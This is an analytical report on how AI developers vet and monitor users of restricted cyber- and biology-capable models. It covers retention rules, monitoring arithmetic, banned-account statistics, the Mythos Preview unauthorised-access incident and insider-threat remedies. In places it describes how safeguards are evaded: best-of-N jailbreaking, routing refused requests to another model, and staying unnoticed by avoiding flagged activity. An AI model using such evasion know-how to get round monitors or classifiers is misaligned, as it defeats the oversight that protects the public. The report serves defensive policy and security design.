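OpenAI gave the same reason for its new monitoring system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Some attacks on the safeguards can also be seen only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Anthropic cites these attacks as one reason for keeping records in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

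The same problem arises outside cybersecurity. Anthropic banned a user who was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers looked routine, but briefings to the buyer's director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Single requests can also make honest users look guilty, such as the defender who asks for a working exploit to test a repair.

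### Why approval makes monitoring harder

When serving the general public, a developer can block anything that looks suspicious and accept some mistakes. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5.1 caused fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic still expected its classifiers to stop some benign work.

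Approved users join a programme to avoid that margin. OpenAI said that approved defenders in its GPT-5.5 programme would meet fewer classifier refusals for malware analysis, reverse engineering and checking patches. It continued to block credential theft, stealth and attacks on other people's systems. Testers in the higher tiers also need to imitate some of those techniques, so a warning that would be alarming on an ordinary account may reflect routine red-team work. The remaining blocks are also not fully reliable. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reported obtaining prohibited help after joining Anthropic's programme in April 2026.

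The developer can compare an approved account's activity with the applicant's stated purpose and employer and, for Anthropic's higher tiers, with the team that is supposed to be using the model. The target of the activity is probably the most useful clue. Anthropic's basic approval covers an organisation's own systems, so an attempt to break into someone else's should stand out.

As an exception, Anthropic also lets approved users look for flaws under bug bounty schemes, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. A monitor that treated participation in a bounty scheme as proof of innocence would have cleared this person.

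### What 832 banned accounts looked like

The largest published study of people who misused a model for hacking is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose those with enough detail to map the user's activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

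Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated by adding scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a user who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that user a score above zero. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

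About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, and 65% to hide or disguise code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk.

Several things that investigators usually look at were poor guides to an account's risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score and explained about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was little better, and whether people used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool made no measurable difference. A suspected state-sponsored spying campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built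 software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping people mount more advanced attacks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

A study of banned accounts can reveal little about the people who weren't caught. Suppose 900 attackers are careless and 100 are careful, and a developer catches 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. It would ban 810 careless attackers and 10 careful ones, so careful attackers would make up about 1% of the sample. Half of the 180 still at large would be careful. The real proportions are unknown, but the Anthropic sample probably also overrepresents careless attackers, and choosing only well-documented cases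 may have made this worse. Anthropic's classifiers also helped find and score the accounts, so the results partly reflect what those classifiers detect.

The bigger limitation for a trusted access programme is that the study had no honest users for comparison. Lateral movement may be a good warning sign among the public, because few people have an innocent reason for it, but penetration testers do it as part of their job. The study also ended before Anthropic's verification programme opened, so it cannot show how well the same signs would work on approved accounts.

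### How many flags are right

In the earlier invented example of 10,000 applicants, the checks approved 9,481 legitimate users and 4 malicious ones. If a monitor flags 1% of the legitimate accounts and 3 of the 4 malicious ones, it produces about 98 flags, of which 3 are correct.

A flagged account is then about 70 times as likely to be malicious as a random approved account, so the monitor is useful, but 97% of flagged accounts still belong to innocent people. The table shows how these results change under different assumptions. All its figures are illustrative.

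| Monitor | Legitimate accounts flagged | Malicious accounts caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of legitimate accounts, catches 3 of 4 | 95 | 3 | 3% |
| Higher threshold: flags 0.1%, catches 2 | 9 | 2 | 17% |
| Lower threshold: flags 5%, catches all 4 | 474 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Mistakes normal security work for attack: flags 10%, catches 3 | 948 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Flags 1%, then keeps only accounts with a second warning sign | 5 | 2 | 30% |

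In the last row, the second sign, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar network, is assumed to appear on 5% of the innocent flagged accounts and on two of the three malicious ones. Requiring both signs removes most of the false alarms but misses one more attacker. It works this well only if the signs are independent. A tester who travels to a client's office may trigger both for the same innocent reason. An insider working at the usual desk will never trigger the second sign.

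Using the second sign to decide which flags to review first is safer than discarding the flags that lack it. At four hours per review, 98 flags would take one analyst about 390 hours, or ten weeks. A team with time for only 30 reviews would find about one of the three attackers if it chose flags at random. If it started with the accounts showing both signs, it would find two of the attackers within the first seven reviews.

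A developer that reports its monitor's false-alarm rate also needs to state the period it covers. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts each month, independently of earlier months, it will flag about 11% of them (1 − 0.99¹²) at least once over a year, which is more than 1,000 defenders. If the 1% applied to each day instead, it would flag about 97% of them within the year.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they cleared 95% of the innocent flagged accounts, they would still punish about five legitimate users, which is more than the number of attackers they could catch.

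### What the developer can see

Every method of combining signals requires records. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required organisations that use its most capable models to let it keep requests and answers for 30 days. The rule covers the Mythos models and the Fable models built on them, including version 5.2 of each, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. The system deletes everything after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires Anthropic to keep it.

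A 30-day window is long enough to connect the steps of most attacks Anthropic has described. But if a user carried out one step every six weeks, the window would never include two steps, and Anthropic would see the connection only if an earlier step had been flagged and kept on file.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires data retention for everyone, but an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models with zero data retention for its own internal work. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The developer loses the ability to go back and reread last week's requests after something suspicious happens today.

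Anthropic and OpenAI are each building a system meant to let software examine stored requests over time without the developer's staff reading them. Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing.

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can examine a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day retention | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
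| Zero data retention with an exemption | Nowhere after processing | Nobody can reread the content; only live checks apply |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff; Anthropic review is not required |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |

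Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that scans a rolling window of traffic for attempts at serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Flags go straight to the customer. This works well if, for example, a bank employee's key has been stolen, because the bank can check with the employee in minutes. It works badly if the suspect is the person who receives the flags, or if the whole company is a front. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a flag.

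OpenAI's system gives the developer slightly more to act on. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company receives a signal showing the kind of activity involved and can use it to decide on enforcement. But a signal such as "exploit development, high severity" could describe either an authorised test or a break-in, and OpenAI cannot tell which unless the customer agrees to share the content.

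Accounts belonging to different customers may also be harder to connect when each customer holds its own records. An attacker who spreads a campaign across keys stolen from three companies might produce one weak signal at each. How well either system handles this depends on how much information the signals carry between customers.

OpenAI already requires Private Safety Processing for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, according to its help page. For other Daybreak models, joining the programme does not change a customer's retention settings. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible organisations could use Fable with zero data retention in the meantime.

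### Cloud and third-party platforms

Many companies use a model through a cloud provider instead of the developer, which gives the developer less direct access to the records. For example, when customers use Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

Google's customers who want access under the Cyber Verification Program have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. The programme normally requires human review of automated flags, which Bedrock does not yet support, so for now Anthropic accepts Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. Oddly, this means that ordinary customers who would have accepted review have to wait, while exempt customers, whose requests nobody can reread, may get in. This makes sense only if Anthropic vetted the exempt organisations more closely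 before granting the exemption.

People who use Claude through another company's product can apply for the two lower tiers after linking their accounts to Anthropic. This should help Anthropic distinguish approved users from the product's other customers. Anthropic also requires data retention for defensive products that approved firms build for their own clients. The firm is an intermediary between Anthropic and the person using the product, so the retained records may be the only evidence of what that person was trying to do.

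OpenAI offers Daybreak through Bedrock but still approves each customer itself. A developer that does this controls who gets access, but it needs a separate agreement with the cloud provider about logs, flags and how quickly either company can cut off a customer.

### Privacy objections and the replies

Business customers objected strongly to data retention. Law firms handle privileged documents, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may read. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* mentions concerns about GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Customers also told Anthropic that if another company stored their data, they would have to notify all their clients and update contracts.

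Approved security teams have a further reason to worry, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws, sometimes with a working exploit attached. A month of such requests from thousands of defenders would be among the most valuable things an intruder could steal from a developer.

Another concern, raised by the consultancy Forrester in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, is that governments might now be able to see content kept for safety monitoring. A developer cannot be forced to hand over content it does not hold.

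Anthropic replied that some attacks cannot be detected without stored records. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and admitted that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI responded by promising to keep zero data retention. By the end of August, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic was offering eligible customers a way to avoid it.

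Customer-held storage meets much of the confidentiality objection, since the records stay under the customer's own keys. It offers less protection against a malicious customer, which is the case that matters most to an access programme. That is a reasonable trade for general office work at a large bank. The developer has a much stronger case for insisting that its own reviewers can read flagged content when the customer is a small testing firm with access to the least restricted cyber models. A compromise would be to let the customer hold the records but require it to open them after a serious flag or lose access.

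Keeping no logs can also hurt honest customers. If someone misuses a customer's stolen key, the customer may need the logs to prove that someone else made the requests.

### How long attacks ran

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the best public evidence of how quickly monitoring works. It rarely gives the date when the company first noticed a case, but it gives some idea of how long the activity lasted and how much attackers did in that time.

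| Case | Period reported | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion group linked to ShinyHunters, developer token | About 3 hours | Went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems |
| Another member of the same group | About 34 hours | Copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 companies' accounts |
| Attacks on AI companies | About 4 days | Tried one successful method on roughly 30 companies |
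| ShinyHunters group, stolen AI key | About 3 weeks | Attacked other organisations at the key owner's expense |
| Hacktivist using stolen AI keys | A month | Broke into at least 14 organisations |
| Chinese-speaking group searching for new flaws | At least a month | Found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment |

These periods are not detection times. A key may have stopped working because its owner cancelled it, and Anthropic may have been watching an account for days before closing it. Anthropic also considered these cases notable, so they may have lasted longer than most.

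If a monitor combines an account's scores once a day, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has about an 88% chance of finishing before the next check. Only blocking the request as it is made, or updating the combined score continuously, could stop an attack that finishes between checks. Daily checks are frequent enough for a month-long campaign. If such a campaign runs its full length, the monitor probably scored the activity too low or nobody reviewed the flag.

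The Chinese-speaking group shows how hard the scoring can be. Its automated agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock and tested exploits in the group's own laboratory. Much of that resembles the work of an approved vulnerability researcher. But the group also tried to break into other organisations' live systems, targeting about 50 of them, which an honest researcher could not explain.

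Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to these cyber cases, but elsewhere in the report it describes what triggered two other investigations. A tip from outside researchers led it to an account producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, and a classifier block on a biology request led it to investigate a whole platform. The block stopped the request, but it was more valuable as a lead for investigators. A developer that does not investigate after a successful block would miss such leads.

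### When to act on a suspicion

Before accusing the account's owner of misuse, the developer has to find out whether someone else is using the account. If sign-ins come from a new place and the style of work changes suddenly, the developer should first cancel the keys and sessions and contact the owner through a channel a thief would not control. The owner can keep their approval once the account is secure.

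The amount of evidence the developer needs should depend on the action it plans to take. Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *H* the harm the action would prevent if the user is malicious, and *C* the harm it would do if the user is innocent. The action is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *H/C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the example with 3 correct flags out of 98, (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 32, so the developer should act on a single flag only if the harm prevented would be at least 32 times the harm the action would do to an innocent user. Asking a tester to confirm who authorised a test easily meets this threshold, because it takes them a few minutes. Closing the account of a company that is fighting off an intruder may not. If both warning signs are present, the required ratio falls to about 2.4, and a temporary suspension becomes much easier to justify.

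The calculation also explains why a developer might suspend an account in its highest tier before investigating. Even a 3% chance of an attack on a power grid can outweigh a day of lost work, though suspending first is fair only if the review is actually finished within a day.

### Limits, suspension and appeal

Partial limits let a developer reduce the danger before it is sure that a user is misusing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two such limits for accounts the company considers higher risk. The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and the monitoring system takes more of the surrounding activity into account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained the stricter refusals into the model itself. A developer could also move an approved user down a tier, restrict the model to a test machine or require the user to sign in again with a hardware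 key.

A limit that the user cannot detect avoids warning an attacker, but an innocent defender sees only a model that has become less helpful and may trust its incomplete answers. Telling the user that a restriction is in place is usually better, and the developer can do so without revealing what triggered it.

Suspension makes sense when the evidence is strong but incomplete, or when the activity could do serious damage within hours. Permanent removal should rest on evidence a person has checked, such as confirmation from a targeted company that it never agreed to a test. Anthropic reserves sole discretion, which lets it act quickly but leaves users with no published standard of evidence to cite in an appeal.

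Users can also lose access without being suspected of misuse. An individual who turns off the required account security can lose Daybreak, and turning it back on does not restore access. According to OpenAI's help page, the user has to verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. This is strict for someone who has lost a hardware key, but it also stops a thief from turning the protection off briefly and keeping access. OpenAI does tell these users which requirement they failed.

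An appeal over suspected misuse needs the same kind of notice. The developer could give the account, the dates and the general type of activity, and ask for a contract or a letter from the owner of the systems under test. An honest tester should already have one. Under Private Safety Processing, customers can review their own records and decide what to show OpenAI. Customers with zero data retention who keep no records of their own may have nothing to show. Someone other than the original analyst should decide the appeal quickly, because most people who reach this stage in the example are innocent.

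### Who else should know

If the approval belongs to an organisation, the developer will usually need to contact that organisation, which can check work schedules, interview the user and disable their company login. The developer should not send the warning to the suspect's inbox or to an administrator who may be involved. Anthropic asks firms that serve outside customers to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the arrangement. The same requirement would be useful for every organisation in the higher tiers. If the organisation itself appears to be a front, a warning will only give it time to destroy evidence.

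Police and other authorities can search premises or identify the person behind a rented account, which a developer cannot do. Anthropic informed authorities, industry partners and victims after it banned the ShinyHunters accounts. Warning the victims is often the most urgent step, since closing an AI account does not remove an intruder from their network. Reporting a weak suspicion to the police is premature, and the report could affect an innocent security researcher for longer than any suspension would.

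A ban also has to cover any other accounts the person has or tries to open. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI statement on violence, describes enforcement that includes disabling an account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. This is difficult with ordinary accounts. The operator of the biology platform was back on Claude within days of its ban and soon had subscriptions under new identities. Returning to a trusted access programme is harder, because a banned user needs another verified identity or another willing account holder.

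Users who lose access to one developer's models can still apply to a competitor. Anthropic shares findings with other AI developers when the same group has used their models, and it gives industry partners technical details such as attackers' network addresses. Sharing an address that attackers control is unlikely to harm an innocent person, but sharing a suspected user's name is much riskier because one developer's mistake could shut a defender out of every leading model at once. Developers should therefore exchange names only after a human review has confirmed the misuse, record which company supplied the evidence, and pass on a correction if the user wins an appeal.

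## Limiting harm from approved users and their contractors

Monitoring is weakest against insiders, because a penetration tester who has turned against a client sends much the same requests as an honest one. A trusted access programme therefore also has to limit how much harm any one approved person can do, and it relies on that person's employer for most of those limits.

### How insider risk arises

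Some insiders mean harm from the start. They apply under their own names, or take a job at a company that already has access, and behave well until the vetting is over.

Some approved users form the intention to cause harm only after they are approved. An employee may lose a promotion, fall into debt or receive threats from a government that has power over their family. Checks at approval cannot detect a later change of intention, and a clean record afterwards proves little. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a freelance team in Russia that opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began building software for an armed drone swarm in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. The team was hiding its location, so it was not a trusted user, but an approved account could have the same history.

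Careless users can cause harm without intending to. The same report describes an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who was building an internal system with Moonshot's Kimi model and gave it internal code and working credentials from several companies. Because Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, the credentials reached a business the engineer had never dealt with. An approved researcher could expose an unfixed flaw the same way, by pasting its details into a convenient tool.

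Contractors get access through the company that hires them. For example, a bank with an approved account might hire a consultancy, which then hires a freelancer, and the developer has checked neither. The developer also has its own contractors, including firms that test its models before release, and those firms' staff may be able to use a restricted model without going through the access programme.

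### The employer picks the users

When a developer approves an organisation, it lets that organisation's managers choose the individual users. In Anthropic's programme, those managers can add people up to the cap without reapplying.

Managers are in some ways better placed than the developer to choose who gets access. They see their staff every day and may know who is angry, frightened or in debt, while the developer has only a form to go on. But a manager under pressure to finish a test will pick whoever is skilled and available. The manager's company would also suffer only part of the harm if access leaked, because most victims of a stolen exploit would be other organisations.

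David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably had access to Claude Mythos Preview (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). His estimate is plausible, since 50 people at each of 40 companies would make 2,000 users. The developer might have dealt directly with only a few dozen of them.

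A developer could ask each organisation for a register of its users, listing each person's employer, the manager who vouched for them and the date their work ends. Without vetting everyone on the register, the developer could notice that a quarter of a bank's users work for an outside consultancy, or that the same freelancer appears at three companies. The register would need strong protection, since spies and criminals could use it to choose whom to bribe.

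### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was giving Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg cited documents and one anonymous source. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claims, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

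Bloomberg's source said that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials. The group reportedly located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes this as guessing the model's web address.

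The group seems to have been motivated more by curiosity than by criminal intent. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says its members wanted information about unreleased AI models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. SiliconANGLE adds that they reportedly avoided offensive work so they wouldn't be noticed. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

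Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. A week later, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, said that Anthropic had reported revoking the access and had no other access control concerns. The bulletin also cites press reports that three people were involved. It is weak evidence on details because it relays what others said and gives the wrong date for the model's release.

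Anthropic reportedly revoked access, which implies that someone had access they should not have had. The date of first use, the method and the size of the group come from Bloomberg's source and documents. The claim about other unreleased models is the most doubtful, because it fits poorly with Anthropic reporting no other concerns. It could still be true if the vendor held those models for evaluation and Anthropic cut off all access at once.

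The controls in the table are judgements about what would have helped if the source's account is right.

| Reported step | Basis | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The group used a contractor's credentials | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic referred only to a vendor's environment | Sign-in tied to one person and a managed device, unless that person relayed the requests |
| The group worked out where the model was | Bloomberg's source | A separate permission for each model, so that knowing its location is not enough |
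| The credentials worked for Mythos Preview on 7 April | Bloomberg's source and documents | Limiting vendor staff to the models in their current assignment |
| Use continued for two weeks | Bloomberg's source, with screenshots and a demonstration | Alerts for new devices, and comparison of each login's use with the work assigned to it |
| The group built simple websites | Bloomberg's source | Comparison with assigned work; content filters would have had nothing to block |

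A separate permission for each model would probably have been the best of these controls, because it works whatever the user's motives. It would have failed only if the contractor's employee had actually been assigned to evaluate Mythos. In that case, the remaining defence would have been noticing that several people were using one person's login.

Anthropic referred to "a report claiming" unauthorised access, which suggests it learned of the problem from outside. If the group got in on 7 April, it had 14 days before the story appeared. A group that wanted exploits could have collected many in that time.

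Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the case shows "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". That is a fair criticism of a system that lets someone in with a valid login and a lucky guess, but less fair to access controls in general, since a permission check on the server is part of the architecture. The group used well-known techniques, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), so well-known defences should have been able to stop it.

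Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The incident doesn't support that, because the group had a member on the inside and a foreign intelligence service would have needed to find or recruit one. It could try, though, and a supplier's employee would be an easier target than an engineer at Anthropic.

The reported route to Anthropic's model ran through a supplier that evaluated models, so stricter vetting of partner companies such as Apple or JPMorgan Chase would have made no difference. A developer designing an access programme has to list everyone who can reach the model, including its own testers and suppliers, and apply the programme's rules to all of them.

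### Five biology cases

Lending a login to friends is clearly misuse. A real scientist working on an approved project is much harder to judge, because the research could be either valuable or dangerous. Anthropic's September report describes five such cases without naming the countries, institutions or people. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm.

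| Research | Who was doing it | Reason for concern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, could spread more easily and evade immunity | Virologists seeking a state grant | Work planned at a military institute, though the application presented the researchers as civilians | Better vaccines and treatments |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution, probably with access to virus samples | Could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains |
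| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A customer of a reseller, applying for a grant for a state-associated laboratory | The same knowledge could preserve or strengthen the virus's defences | The plan focused on weakening the virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Some molecules act on targets linked to paralysis | New painkillers and antidepressants |
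| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national research programme | Asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Mostly described as therapeutic |

Anthropic clearly says what drew its attention in only one case, the chikungunya case, where a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. The block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In the orthopoxvirus case, investigators traced the account's logins to a known network of fraudulent accounts, but Anthropic does not say whether that was how it first noticed the account.

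Anthropic could not determine the ultimate purpose of the research in any of the cases. It banned the accounts anyway, after finding that the users had bypassed its regional restrictions and, in some cases, hidden the purpose of their work. The only reason it gives for banning the venom and toxin researchers is that they broke its rules on supported regions. If the toxin researcher had worked openly in a supported country, Anthropic would have faced the harder decision of whether vague progress reports were enough to justify a ban.

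The five researchers had institutions, funding or specialist facilities, which a legitimate biologist would also cite in an application. Their cases show that very little can be inferred about intent from professional credentials. They do not show that a trusted access programme failed, because Anthropic does not describe any of the five as a member of one, and all of them reached Claude by hiding their location or through a reseller.

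Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases partly support this. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through because it had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and a classifier cannot reliably identify an expert's purpose. But a programme's reviewers would be just as unsure about the purpose of work at the same institutions. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so banning every such institution would mostly block harmless work.

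Restricting access to stronger models worked better than judging the user. Classifiers limited the bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help from thousands of messages over weeks of use. The customer working on orthopoxviruses used the far stronger Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

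An honest scientist can also work for a dishonest institution. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors never told them its purpose. They could have passed any test of personal honesty. Controls run by the employer are useless in such a case, so the developer needs outside information about the institution, most likely from governments.

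### The anthrax letters

The closest older case of a trusted expert suspected of misusing dangerous biology is the 2001 anthrax case, in which someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for two decades on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins held a security clearance and had helped with the early investigation. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so they never had to prove their case in court. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

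Investigators found unusual genetic variants in the letters' anthrax and looked for them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories. The samples that carried the full set of variants came from a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. Other people had access to material from the flask, so the genetic match alone could not identify the sender. The FBI also relied on door records showing that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory on an unusually high number of evenings before the letters were sent.

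In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not judge the rest of the FBI's evidence or whether Ivins was guilty. The attack was probably the work of an insider, but real doubt remains.

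It is clearer that the Army missed warnings about Ivins. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records after his death and found a history of serious psychological problems that would have disqualified him from his clearance. The information had been available, but nobody had followed it up.

A 2002 law required the FBI to check criminal, immigration and other records for anyone who needed access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Ivins kept working at the institute for years after those checks began, which shows how little database searches reveal about someone without a criminal record. The Army added a reliability programme that reviews medical and personnel files and continues after a person starts work. Since 2012, federal rules have required laboratories holding the highest-risk agents to assess each person's suitability before giving access, keep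 assessing it afterwards, and give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or colleagues.

Continuous assessment is better suited to intentions that change, but it requires people to report on colleagues, and scientists may avoid treatment for depression for fear of losing their jobs. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. Investigators spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute, before they focused on Ivins. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

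### Why organisations miss insiders

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that managers tend to think of insiders as a problem for other organisations and to place too much faith in vetting. One of their cases is the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards.

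Colleagues often see warning signs and do nothing. They may assume someone else will act, or not want to wreck a career over a suspicion. Ivins is one of the guide's examples. Security rules also weaken over time, because staff work around anything that slows them down and managers who care about deadlines let them.

Bunn and Sagan warn that insiders know the defences and can plan around them. This is especially true of a red team, whose members are paid to break into systems without setting off alarms. They know which events their employer logs, and one of them may have set up the logging.

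The guide covers only disasters, so it shows how organisations fail but not how often. Cases where a good manager talked an employee out of a plan go unreported. Its advice is still useful to a developer reviewing an application for access. A company that can describe the last time it removed somebody's access has given a better answer than one that says it trusts its people completely.

### What the remedies cost

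**Background checks** can find convictions, invented jobs and sometimes debts. They take days or weeks per person, cost money, and are restricted by privacy laws that differ between countries. Their main weakness is that they miss people who turn bad after being checked. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 approved users stay for three years, that one arrives meaning harm, and that one more turns bad each year. A check on arrival that catches half of those who arrive meaning harm would prevent, on average, half a case out of four, and even a perfect check would prevent only one. Checks are worth requiring for the higher tiers, but a developer should not relax other controls because staff have passed them.

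Keeping the user list small reduces the number of people who could misuse their access, but a team may have to wait while its one approved member is on holiday. If the list is too short for the work, people left off it will borrow logins from those on it. The developer then has more users than before and does not know who they are. A developer should ask how many people the job requires, and treat frequent requests from one user at all hours as a possible sign that the list is too short.

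**Separation of duties** means splitting a sensitive job so that no one person can finish it alone. For example, the person who adds users to the account should not be the one who receives misuse warnings, and the person who writes an exploit does not need the passwords for the client's network. An insider would then need an accomplice or a stolen login. A rule that requires this separation will favour large companies, because a bank can easily arrange it and a testing firm with two employees cannot.

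**Second-person approval** goes further by requiring a colleague's agreement before a risky action, such as running an exploit against a live system. If a team needed 40 approvals a week and each took five minutes, the approver would spend about 173 hours a year on them, and the testers would also lose time waiting.

Tired approvers also approve requests without reading them properly. If an approver reads only half the requests properly and recognises four in five of the malicious ones among those, 60% of malicious requests get through. If the approver's lapses were independent, an insider who needed approval at five stages would pass all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), but an approver who trusts a colleague will probably trust them all five times. It helps to rotate approvers and to require approval only at the few points where real damage becomes possible.

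The best second person to approve a penetration test is the owner of the system being tested. A developer could ask the owner to publish a short code on its website before the model will attack that site. This would have shown whether the user had permission in OpenAI's earlier demonstration, where the user supplied only a domain name. The check would not work for research on software that thousands of organisations use, or if an attacker already controls the site and can publish the code.

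**Logs that the company cannot alter** matter when the insider is an administrator or the whole company is complicit. If a company uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to keep the logs in its own cloud account, an administrator with enough control over that account might be able to delete them.

A developer can make tampering visible without reading the content. Each log entry gets a short fingerprint, computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

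*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the new entry and *H* is a hash function, whose output changes completely if its input changes at all. Editing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An administrator could hide an edit by recomputing the whole chain, so the customer's system has to send the latest fingerprint to the developer regularly, say every hour. The developer learns nothing about the requests, but can later tell whether the records it receives are the original ones.

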